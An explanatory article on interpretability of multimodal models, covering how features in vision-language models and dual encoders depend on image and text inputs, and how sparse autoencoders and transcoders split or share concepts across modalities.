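# How features inside multimodal models depend on their input modalities: joint, either-or and no dependence

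## Background: modalities, features and the kinds of dependence

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes more than one kind of input. Each kind, such as images, text or sound, is a modality. The most familiar examples are vision-language models, which take images and text and can, for instance, answer a question about a photograph. The model turns both inputs into long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers, or combinations of them, correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a dog, the colour red or a sentence in French. Researchers who study how these models work internally call such numbers or combinations features.

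A feature in a vision-language model may need the image and the text together, respond to either one alone, depend on only one of them, or depend on neither. To tell whether a model answered from the photograph or guessed from the wording of the question, we have to find out which of these holds. This is harder than it looks because the inputs that activate a feature most strongly can all come from one modality while the other modality still controls it.

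### Two ways to build a vision-language model

The simpler design is the dual encoder, and its best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021. CLIP consists of two separate networks. One turns an image into a vector u, the other turns a text into a vector v of the same length. As *How Much Can CLIP Benefit Vision-and-Language Tasks?* (2021) explains, the two encoders work independently, and only a dot product of their outputs brings image and text together:

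score = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

A high score means the text fits the image. The score is enough to sort photographs into categories or find the picture that matches a caption. The survey *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) calls this arrangement shallow interaction, in contrast to designs where image and text interact inside the deep network.

The other design starts from a language model and feeds it pictures. A language model works on a sequence of tokens, each with its own vector. For text, the tokens are words or pieces of words. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes models such as Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision as having three parts: a vision encoder that extracts visual features, a connector that maps these features to image tokens, and the language model, which takes image and text tokens in one sequence. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) notes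 that after the encoder, the language model treats image tokens as if they were text.

In Google's open model Gemma 3, for example, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*). The language model's 34 layers then process these tokens along with the text. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one position in the sequence to another, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every position separately. "Vision-language model" on its own usually means this second design.

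### Neurons, features and learned dictionaries

A neuron is a single unit in a layer that produces one number, its activation, for any input. "Feature" is a wider term. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both neurons and directions in the space of activations, and notes that researchers still dispute what a feature is. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and it is more active the further the layer's vector of activations extends that way. Directions became popular because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

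A sparse autoencoder finds such directions without anyone saying in advance what they should mean. It is a second network, and it learns to rewrite the model's activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a large set, the dictionary. Its encoder computes a list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector:

ĥ = b + Dz

The columns of D are the feature directions, b is a constant, and each entry of z is a latent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using too much of the dictionary at once.

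A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP and learns to produce that MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. A transcoder can replace the MLP, so researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer produce features in later layers. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for every MLP layer of Gemma 3 and kept only the 48 largest activations each time.

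Neither tool guarantees a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a dictionary can spread a concept over several latents, so an inactive latent does not prove that the information is missing. In a multimodal model, the dictionary can split a concept by modality, with one latent for photographs of dogs and another for the word "dog". Each latent would then look like a single-modality feature even if the model combines the two modalities.

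### Five kinds of dependence

| Kind | When the feature responds | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive (AND) | Only when the relevant content is present in both modalities | "The object the question asks about is red": the question picks out the object, the image supplies its colour |
| Disjunctive (OR) | When either modality has the relevant content; having both adds little | "Dog": a photograph of a dog is enough, and so is the word |
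| Additive | Each modality adds its own amount, whatever the other does | "Food": a picture of a meal raises it, a question about recipes raises it, and the two together raise it by the sum |
| Single-modality | It changes with one modality and not with the other | "The photograph is blurred" |
| Irrelevance | Neither modality changes it | A marker for the first position in the sequence, equally active whatever follows |

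Features for the same concept can depend on modalities in different ways. A "dog" feature may be disjunctive in one model and respond only to photographs in another. The five kinds also do not cover every feature. For example, a feature for "the caption contradicts the picture" depends on both inputs, but it switches off when their content matches.

The names in the table are not standard in research on multimodal models. For example, the 2025 paper *I Spy With My Model's Eye* uses two of them, "disjunctive" and "conjunctive", to describe visual search tasks. In a disjunctive search the target stands out by one simple property, such as colour, while in a conjunctive search it stands out only by a combination of properties. These are all properties of the image, so the terms there don't describe dependence across modalities.

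A classification from neuroscience matches more closely. In *Rate and Temporal Coding Convey Multisensory Information in Primary Sensory Cortices*, Bieler, Sieben and colleagues (2017) recorded from the touch and vision areas of rats' brains while giving the animals a flash of light, a deflection of the whiskers, or both at once, a hundred times each. They sorted the neurons into five groups. "Unimodal" neurons responded only to the area's own sense and "cross-modal" neurons only to the other; both count as single-modality in the table. "Nonresponsive" neurons correspond to irrelevance.

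The remaining two groups were "additive" neurons, whose response to both stimuli together matched the sum of their separate responses, and "nonadditive" neurons, whose response did not. The nonadditive group includes both AND neurons, which exceed the sum, and OR neurons, which fall short of it, so only the sign of the difference distinguishes them. Four runs of an artificial model allow the same comparison for its features.

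### Response, dependence and effect

The usual way to find out what a feature stands for is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. In *Line of Sight*, a 2025 study of the vision-language model LLaVA-Next, human raters looked at such examples and labelled a feature "multimodal" if the images and the texts that activated it fitted the same description. Later layers had a larger share of these features. The label means that image tokens and text tokens can each activate the feature. It doesn't show whether the dependence is disjunctive or additive, because that depends on how adding one modality changes the response when the other is already present.

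A feature depends on an input if changing that input while holding the other fixed changes the feature's activation. A feature can therefore depend on an input that doesn't activate it on its own, and some real neurons behave this way. In *A comparison of multisensory features of two auditory cortical areas*, Merrikhi, Kok and colleagues (2022) recorded from the auditory cortex of six cats and distinguished "bimodal" neurons, which respond to either of two senses, from "subthreshold" neurons. A subthreshold neuron responds to only one sense, but a simultaneous stimulus to another sense significantly strengthens or weakens that response. If a subthreshold neuron responds only to sounds, a researcher who looked only at which stimuli activate it would classify it as auditory and miss the influence of vision.

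Whether a feature affects the answer is a separate question from what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature in a text-only language model that is active on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model's output shifted towards war. Only together do the two observations suggest that the feature concerns trade wars and bidding wars. Across features from four language models, descriptions based on activating inputs better predicted what triggers a feature, while descriptions based on outputs better predicted what it does, often by up to 15 to 30 percent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) likewise scores every feature separately on its tie to the input tokens and its tie to the output.

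A feature can therefore be perfectly conjunctive and have no effect on the output, for example if no later layer uses it. Conversely, a feature that marks the first position is irrelevant in the table's sense, because no image or text changes it, but deleting it could still disrupt the model's answers.

### What the architecture rules out

A model's architecture alone can rule out some kinds of dependence in some of its parts. In a dual encoder, the image encoder's features are computed without the text and the text encoder's features without the image, so none of them can be conjunctive or additive. The score does need both inputs, because each term uᵢvᵢ in the dot product is zero if either factor is zero, but it is computed after the last feature. *ViLT* (2021) argues that such a late and simple interaction may not be enough for complex vision-and-language tasks, which would require the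 modalities to interact inside the network.

Researchers report "cross-modal" features in dual encoders. These typically come from a sparse autoencoder that works on the output vectors of both encoders. A latent is called cross-modal if, for example, it is active on a photograph of a dog and also on the caption "a dog". Either input is enough to activate the latent, so it is disjunctive, but only in a weak sense. Each activation is computed from a single image or text vector, never from both together, so there is no joint response to measure.

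A language model that reads image tokens has no such general barrier, but token order limits what its features can depend on. Most of these models are causal decoders. *RI-Prune* describes the causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later positions. The vector at position 10 in one layer therefore draws only on positions 1 to 10 of the layer below, and the same limit applies at every layer down to the input. If the question follows the image, no feature at an image token can depend on the question.

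Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured how the question's position affects the vectors at the image tokens in the model Qwen3-VL. They compared these vectors with those the model produces for the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the small shift to the system prompt, a fixed instruction at the start of the sequence. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. The difference between the averages is modest, but the mask allows a question to change the vectors at the image tokens only if it comes before the image.

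Most developers recommend putting the image before the question, and in the same study that order gave better answers on four of five models. With Qwen3-VL, accuracy on NaturalBench, a demanding set of visual questions, was 0.351 with the question last and 0.270 with the question first. So in the usual layout, leaving the system prompt aside, a feature at an image token can depend only on the image or on neither input. Conjunctive features can appear only later, at the question or where the answer begins. If the question comes first, the restriction applies to the question tokens instead, and features there cannot depend on the image.

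Within one prompt, the same latent can be single-modality at an image token and conjunctive at the answer position. A claim about its kind of dependence therefore means little without the token position and the order of the inputs. Layer depth also matters, because before the first attention step each token carries only its own content.

Some models relax the causal mask. In Gemma 3, as Yang and colleagues explain, image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, but they still cannot attend to a question that comes after the image. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* argues that causal attention is poorly suited to image tokens. If a model let image tokens attend to later text, they could depend on the question too. A user can also achieve this without changing the model by repeating the image after the question, so that the second copy can depend on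 both the image and the question.

### From concept cells to multimodal neurons

The idea of a single unit that responds to one concept in several forms comes from recordings in the human brain. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues studied eight epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. One patient had a neuron that responded to both pictures of the actress Halle Berry and her written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a 2009 case in which a neuron responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name, both written and spoken.

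Such neurons are now called concept cells, and they are a minority even among selective neurons. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units in 17 patients that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name. The researchers presented the names on their own, so the test shows that either the picture or the name is enough to cause a response, but not whether the two together would cause a stronger one.

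Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017), in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, reproduced the effect in a computer model. Their network had one input stream for photographs of faces and another for images of printed names, with a shared layer on top. It had to reconstruct both inputs from a few active units. The network developed units that responded to a person's face and to the person's name, without anyone designing them. An ordinary autoencoder with an equivalent architecture did not develop such units.

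*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) reported similar units in CLIP. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book hero and to an image of the word "spider". Another neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and the researchers exploited it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

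In all these cases, though, the word is part of the image. The neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, which receives only pixels, not the text given to the text encoder. They respond to a concept in several visual forms, including writing, but they depend on a single modality.

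## Choosing the features to test

Before testing how features depend on image and text, a researcher has to decide which quantities inside the model to treat as features. The usual candidates are the model's neurons, the latents of a sparse autoencoder and the features of a transcoder. The choice matters because the same model can seem to keep image and text separate when tested with one set of features and to combine them when tested with another.

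### Neurons, latents and transcoder features

Neurons are fixed parts of the model, so different teams can test the same ones. However, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Suppose one responds to photographs of dogs and to the word "tax". Either modality can activate it, so a test that only switches the modalities on and off would classify it as disjunctive, even though the two inputs have nothing in common.

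Latents are usually easier to name. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that reads protein amino-acid sequences. They found up to 2,548 interpretable latents per layer, which correlated with up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. But latents depend on the dictionary's size, training data and sparsity rule as well as on the model, and some still have mixed meanings. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) found a latent for park benches in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B that was also active on grass.

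If the model joins the question to the image in an MLP, a transcoder is a better place to look for the joint feature than a sparse autoencoder, because a transcoder imitates the MLP's computation. The circuits that Yang and colleagues traced in Gemma 3 consist of transcoder features. However, a transcoder covers only the MLP, so it misses whatever the attention steps combine.

Both kinds of dictionary set small values to zero, and this alone can change a feature's kind of dependence. For example, if the image and the text each add 1 to a direction in the model, that direction is additive. But if the encoder subtracts 1.5 before it sets negative values to zero, the latent is 0 for either input alone and 0.5 for both together, which makes it conjunctive.

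### One concept, two latents

Another distortion, specific to multimodal models, is that concepts are split by modality. This is common in standard sparse autoencoders trained on the embeddings of a dual encoder, which are the vectors it outputs for images and texts. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls a dictionary modality-split if an image and a text never share an active latent, even when the text describes the image. This is the extreme case, and most real dictionaries are only partly split.

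Take the split "dog" concept again, with latent a for photographs and latent b for the word. In a model that reads images and text together, a researcher could record each latent's highest activation anywhere in the sequence:

| Input | a | b | Larger of the two | Sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog, unrelated text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unrelated photograph, the word "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
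| Photograph of a dog, the word "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger of the two activations behaves disjunctively, because either input is enough and having both adds nothing. A researcher who tests latents one at a time would miss this and report two single-modality features when the model may have one disjunctive concept.

Even when both halves of a feature have been found, the result depends on the rule for combining their activations, a and b, because their sum is additive and the smaller of the two is conjunctive. The rule has to match how later layers use the two latents. If a later layer adds their effects, for example, the sum is the right quantity to test.

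### How dictionaries split

The main evidence that splitting is common comes from Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The data were 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each latent they computed a modality score, a close relative of the Modality Dominance Score that other researchers use to screen features:

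modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on texts)

A score of 1 means only images activate the latent, 0 means only texts do, and 0.5 means both do equally. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. The pattern became sharper when the researchers weighted each latent by its energy, which is its average activation over the data. Almost all the energy was in latents that respond to a single modality.

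High-energy latents tend to recur across training runs. On SigLIP2, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 4,096 latents from different random starting points and matched their directions. The average similarity was 0.16 over whole dictionaries but 0.92 for the 512 latents with the most energy, which carried about 99% of the total. The high-energy latents also stayed much the same when they varied the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image. A claim about a rare latent, such as one for yaks, is less secure because the latent may not appear in another training run.

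A stable split could still come from the autoencoder. To check, the researchers tested how well each latent's direction could distinguish image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though their latents responded to only one modality. This happens because the sparsity rule keeps only the highest-scoring latents. Suppose texts about dogs score between 0.20 and 0.40 on some direction, photographs of dogs score between 0.15 and 0.35, and the rule keeps only scores above 0.35. The two ranges mostly overlap, but only texts activate the latent. In a blog post on the study, Papadimitriou and colleagues note that even a slight asymmetry between the modalities can have this effect.

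To find latents that belong together, they introduced the bridge score. For an image latent i and a text latent j with directions dᵢ and dⱼ, it is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ on the image × zⱼ on its caption) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The bridge score is high if the two latents are active on matching pairs and point in similar directions. The links are often many-to-many. For example, an image latent for surfboards connects to a cluster of text latents for related descriptions. The score is therefore useful for choosing candidates to test jointly, but a high score doesn't prove that two latents stand for one concept. Different concepts that appear together, such as surfboards and waves, can also score high. Latents that are often active also tend to score higher, because the first factor is a plain average of products.

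### Autoencoders that share latents

Changing the encoder alone can reduce the split. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an autoencoder on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time. It finds the direction d that best fits the embedding x, subtracts that part, and repeats the search on the remainder:

r = x − (d · x)d

With d of length 1, the remainder r has no component along d. Suppose an image embedding is the sum of an "image" part and a "dog" part, and a caption's embedding is the sum of a "text" part and the same "dog" part. A standard encoder scores all latents at once against the whole sum. Matching pursuit can remove the "image" or "text" part first, leaving similar remainders that can activate the same latent. Costa and colleagues suggest this is why their method finds more shared latents. On COCO, standard autoencoders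 for CLIP again gave modality scores near 0 and 1, while matching pursuit gave a much flatter distribution with many scores in the middle. Matching pursuit is greedy, so an early choice that fits well may not belong to the best overall combination.

Kaushik and colleagues instead changed the training objective. Their group-sparse autoencoder trains on matching pairs and adds a penalty on the activations z of the image and w of its caption:

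penalty = Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If the image activates one latent at strength 1 and the caption activates a different one at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If both activate the same latent at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing a latent lowers the penalty. A second version also hides the same random set of latents for the image and the caption during training, so that both can activate only the remaining latents.

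They tested the result by classifying pictures from the latents alone, comparing each picture's latents with those of each category's name. This can work only if images and texts share latents. With CLIP embeddings, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories, rose from 0.657 for a standard autoencoder to 0.808 with the penalty and 0.842 with hiding as well. CLIP's full embeddings reach 0.916. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, accuracy rose less, from 0.303 to 0.373, and the full embeddings reach 0.686. The method also helped with music and text. Accuracy on a test of musical genres rose from 0.376 to 0.705 with the penalty alone, close to the 0.710 of the original embeddings.

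The number of shared latents depends heavily on how they are counted. Kaushik and colleagues call a latent shared if at least one image and at least one text in 10,000 pairs activate it. By this count, 5,364 of the 8,192 latents in a standard autoencoder for CLIP, trained on COCO, were already shared, and the full method raised the number to 6,909. This is compatible with the finding that nearly all the energy is in single-modality latents, because a latent that is active on thousands of photographs and one caption counts as shared here but as an image latent when measured by energy.

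### Does a split dictionary imply a better one?

Kaushik and colleagues also prove that an unsplit dictionary exists whenever a split one does, provided that every image embedding x has a positive inner product with the embedding y of its caption. Their argument starts by writing both as sums of dictionary directions with non-negative weights:

x · y = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ wⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) > 0

The dictionary is split, so the image's latents i are different from the caption's latents j. The sum can be positive only if some image direction dᵢ overlaps with some text direction dⱼ. The proof divides dⱼ into a part along dᵢ and a remainder, and adds the remainder to the dictionary as a new direction. The caption's reconstruction can now use dᵢ and the remainder in place of dⱼ, so the caption shares latent i with the image, and both reconstructions are as good as before.

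Repeating this for n pairs adds up to n directions to the dictionary, and each embedding needs at most one more active latent. The theorem therefore shows that perfect reconstruction doesn't require a split dictionary, but not that a good unsplit dictionary of the same size exists. With millions of training pairs, the construction would need far more new directions than the original dictionary's 8,192. The theorem also guarantees only some overlap between an image's latents and its caption's. This overlap can be slight and need not correspond to a concept a person would recognise.

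### The equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from an assumption about what a shared concept should look like. If latent k stands for a concept that both modalities express, its average squared activation should be the same on images and on texts:

average of zₖ² over images = average of zₖ² over texts

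This "Iso-Energy" condition is necessary but not sufficient for their kind of shared concept, since a latent that is active on photographs of dogs and texts about cats could meet it. Their aligned autoencoder uses a stricter signal, adding to the matching-pursuit design a small reward for similar activations on an image and its own caption.

They first tested it on artificial data whose true directions they knew. When the shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, the autoencoder without the reward recovered which latents were active with an accuracy of 0.29, while the aligned one reached 0.52. When the directions differed, both reached about 0.82, so the reward did no harm there at the small weight they used.

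In six real dual encoders, the researchers measured the ratio of the image-caption match that came from shared latents to the match that came from single-modality ones. With the reward, this ratio rose from 0.327 to 4.232 in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other five models. Deleting all the single-modality latents then hardly affected retrieval (finding the right image for a text or the reverse) in five of the six models, where recall fell by at most 0.021. In the smaller CLIP, recall fell by 0.125, so some of its single-modality latents still carried information that images and captions share.

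### One concept, two directions

All of these remedies use one latent, with one direction, to represent a concept in both modalities. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a concept has the same direction in both. They trained separate autoencoders on the image embeddings and the text embeddings of four dual encoders and looked for pairs of latents that are active on matching images and captions. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Even among pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, the directions typically differed. Lee and colleagues call this cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

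Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, assume such a difference in their method, which learns a rotation from the text concepts to the image embeddings. Because they assume the difference, their work is not independent evidence for it.

If the directions differ, an autoencoder with enough latents reconstructs the embeddings best by giving each direction its own latent. The split then follows from accurate reconstruction. Merging the two has a cost that Lee and colleagues calculate for a single concept. Let φ be the image direction and ψ the text direction, both of length 1, with cosine similarity ρ. The best single direction lies halfway between them, and it captures a share (1 + ρ)/2 of each one's squared length. The lost share is

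1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2

Merging the baseball pair (ρ = 0.58) would lose 21% of the concept's squared strength in each modality. With either the group-sparse penalty or the equal-energy reward, the best solution provably keeps the two latents separate when the weight is small and merges them when it is above a critical value. If the group-sparse penalty is too large, it switches both latents off.

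Their own remedy keeps the two autoencoders separate and pairs up latents afterwards, choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They compared the methods on CLIP with the same total number of parameters:

| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Correct caption ranked first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| Shared, with equal-energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
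| Shared, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| Two separate autoencoders, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Matching afterwards gave by far the best retrieval without worsening reconstruction. The group-sparse penalty did slightly better on ImageNet but reconstructed the embeddings less well. The equal-energy reward did worse than no reward. This differs from the results of Dhimoïla and colleagues, possibly because they used matching pursuit, while Lee and colleagues used autoencoders that keep the highest-scoring latents.

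One-to-one matching can pair each image latent with only one text latent. If an image latent corresponds to a cluster of text latents, as the bridge scores suggest, the method has to pair the rest of the cluster with image latents that match them less well.

### Is the split in the model or in the method?

Part of the split between image and text latents comes from the method. Matching pursuit reduces the split without any reward for sharing, and many single-modality latents have directions that barely distinguish images from texts. On artificial data, an autoencoder without the reward recovered the concepts poorly even when both modalities used identical directions. A standard dictionary with few shared latents is therefore weak evidence that the model has few shared concepts.

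It is harder to tell whether a shared concept has one direction for both modalities or a separate direction for each. Lee and colleagues assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Under that assumption, any systematic distance between image and caption embeddings must come from differences in the concepts' directions. But a photograph usually shows far more than its caption mentions. Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the distance to latents for things found in only one modality, such as poor cropping in images. When they removed these latents, the image and text embeddings largely merged.

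That result doesn't settle the question either, because their reward had already pushed the dictionary towards one direction per concept. The reward also raised the reconstruction error in the smaller CLIP from 0.141 to 0.163, as we would expect if it had merged different directions, but in SigLIP2 the error stayed at 0.115. The answer may well vary between models and between concepts.

The main risk in studying modality dependence this way is that a reward for sharing creates disjunctive features. A merged latent responds to both photographs of baseball and the word "baseball", so it looks like an OR feature. If the model has separate directions for the two and later layers treat them differently, the OR exists only in the dictionary. Training on pairs of images and captions could also lead an autoencoder to merge things that merely occur together, such as photographs of beaches and the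 word "holiday".

The simplest way to check for this is to look at the model's activations along a latent's direction before the encoder sets any values to zero. If both modalities raise the activation, a latent that fires for only one of them is selective because of the cut-off. Another check is to compare the reconstruction errors for images and for texts separately, with and without the reward, since merging distinct directions should increase both errors.

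A difference between image and text directions also needs a baseline, because two autoencoders trained on the same data don't find identical directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.92 between training runs, which suggests that chance alone doesn't explain a value of 0.58 for common concepts, though it might explain the value for rare ones. The two studies used different set-ups, so this comparison is only approximate. Researchers could also train with the reward on randomly mismatched images and captions. Any shared latents that still appeared would be products of the loss.

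Kaushik and colleagues check whether the images and texts that activate a latent are related in meaning by measuring their similarity with a different multimodal model. By this measure, too, their method produced more coherent shared latents than a standard autoencoder. The measure can reveal a latent that activates on unrelated inputs, such as images of dogs and texts about taxes, but it can't show whether the original model uses one direction for both modalities or a separate direction for each.

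Nearly all of this evidence comes from dual encoders, and both Lee and colleagues and Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether it applies to models that generate text. Liao and colleagues trained a single dictionary on the image and text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and some of its latents did respond to both. They then added a penalty that made latents follow coherent regions of the image. The penalty applied only to image tokens, but it also made the text side of the shared latents more coherent, and at layer 5 the share of latents with matching image and text descriptions rose by 4.3%. So how researchers train a dictionary on one modality can change what its latents appear to mean in the other.

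### Does a second modality bring new features?

Another way to go beyond a single dictionary is to compare models with and without a second modality. Steenwyk's *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares ESM-2, which reads only amino-acid sequences, with ESM-3, which can also read structure tokens that describe a protein's three-dimensional shape. Of the features that sparse autoencoders found, 78% converged between the two models, compared with 14.2% in a random control. The converging features also identified functional sites better than the rest, scoring 0.925 against 0.661, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

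The ESM-3 features that responded most to structure tokens, 15.2% of the total, resembled ESM-2's features more closely than did the features that structure tokens left unchanged, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.45 respectively. Structure still affected ESM-3's output. When Steenwyk disabled the attention head through which most structural information enters the model, predictions of local structure changed at 40% of positions, compared with fewer than 17% when random heads in the same layer were disabled.

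Most of ESM-3's features therefore have counterparts that a model can learn from sequences alone. This fits disjunctive or additive dependence but doesn't establish either. The two models also differ in size and training objective, and a feature in ESM-3 could depend on structure tokens even if ESM-2 computes its counterpart without them. Testing this requires running ESM-3 itself with and without each input.

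## Screening features by their response to each modality

The easiest way to look for modality dependence is to run a model on many ordinary inputs, record how active each feature is, and sort the features by the modality that activates them. A single pass through the data covers every feature and requires no altered inputs or interventions in the model. This sorting is nearly enough to determine a feature's dependence in a dual encoder, but in a language model that processes image tokens, it can put features with different kinds of dependence into the same class.

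### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, define a Modality Dominance Score for CLIP and related models. They give the model about 15,000 images with their captions and compute, for each feature,

R = average over all pairs of |x| / (|x| + |y|)

where x is the feature's activation on the image and y its activation on the caption. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only captions do. The class boundaries depend on the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the scores of all features in the model:

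- text-dominant: R < μ − σ
- cross-modal: μ − σ < R < μ + σ
- image-dominant: R > μ + σ

One image-dominant feature in CLIP responded to repeating patterns, a text-dominant one to descriptions of happy couples, and a cross-modal one to outdoor scenery. Yan and colleagues scored four models, including DeCLIP, which also learns from pairs of images and pairs of texts:

| Model | Text-dominant | Cross-modal | Image-dominant |
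|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.5% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| DeCLIP | 17.3% | 64.5% | 18.3% |
| CLIP with an added layer that allows no negative values | 12.1% | 73.9% | 14.0% |
| CLIP with a sparse autoencoder | 19.7% | 34.4% | 45.9% |

These shares are easy to misread because the class boundaries differ between models. If a model's mean score were 0.8, a feature at 0.8 would count as cross-modal even though images supplied most of its activation. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 68% of features fall in the middle class, whatever the mean. The 82% share for CLIP therefore means that its scores cluster tightly around their mean, but those features don't necessarily respond equally to images and text.

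The Modality Dominance Score also differs from the modality score that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, which averages the activations first and then takes the ratio. Suppose a feature has activations of 9 on an image and 1 on its caption, then 0 on a second image and 1 on its caption. The Modality Dominance Score is (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, which looks balanced. The modality score is 4.5/(4.5 + 1) = 0.82, which looks dominated by images. They differ because the Modality Dominance Score counts every pair equally, including those on which the feature is barely active.

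The sign of an activation also matters, because CLIP's raw activations can be negative. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, first defined the score without absolute values, so activations of 3 and −2 gave a score of 3. They described CLIP's scores as skewed towards text, whereas the 2026 paper describes a skew towards images. Absolute values keep the score between 0 and 1 but hide differences in sign. A feature with activations of −2 on images and 2 on their captions gets a balanced score of 0.5, even though it lowers the match between image and caption.

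A feature that has the same value on every input also scores 0.5. The cross-modal class can therefore contain irrelevant features as well as disjunctive ones, unless the researcher checks that each feature's activation varies with the content.

Yan and colleagues tested the classes by deleting features from a larger CLIP model and training simple classifiers on the rest. Deleting 426 image-dominant features lowered accuracy on images from 0.776 to 0.750, while deleting 426 random ones lowered it to 0.757. Deleting 554 text-dominant features lowered accuracy on texts from 0.713 to 0.683, while deleting random ones lowered it to 0.693. Both differences from random deletion are in the expected direction but only about one percentage point.

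The group sizes also don't fit the stated boundaries. The text-dominant group contains 54% of the model's 1,024 features, but at most half of any set of numbers can lie at least one standard deviation below the mean. The deletion test must have used some other rule to sort the features.

### Visual, text, multimodal and unknown neurons

A researcher can compare activations on image and text tokens within one sequence if the language model reads both. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) did this for all 352,256 MLP neurons of LLaVA 1.5 in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They ran the model on 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions and kept the 50 samples that activated each neuron most.

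A sample counts as "visual-activated" if more than four image tokens have an activation above 2, and as "text-activated" if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3. A sample that meets only one condition is a visual or a text sample. One that meets both is multimodal, and one that meets neither is unknown. The share of each type among the 50 samples gives the probability that the neuron belongs to that class, so 45 visual samples make it a visual neuron with probability 0.9. The shares of neurons with a probability above 80% were:

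| Class | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |

Together these make up only about 31% of the neurons in either model. The other 69% have no clear class because their classification varies between samples. Any figure for "multimodal neurons" therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. In both models, the clearest visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and the clearest multimodal neurons were most common in the late layers.

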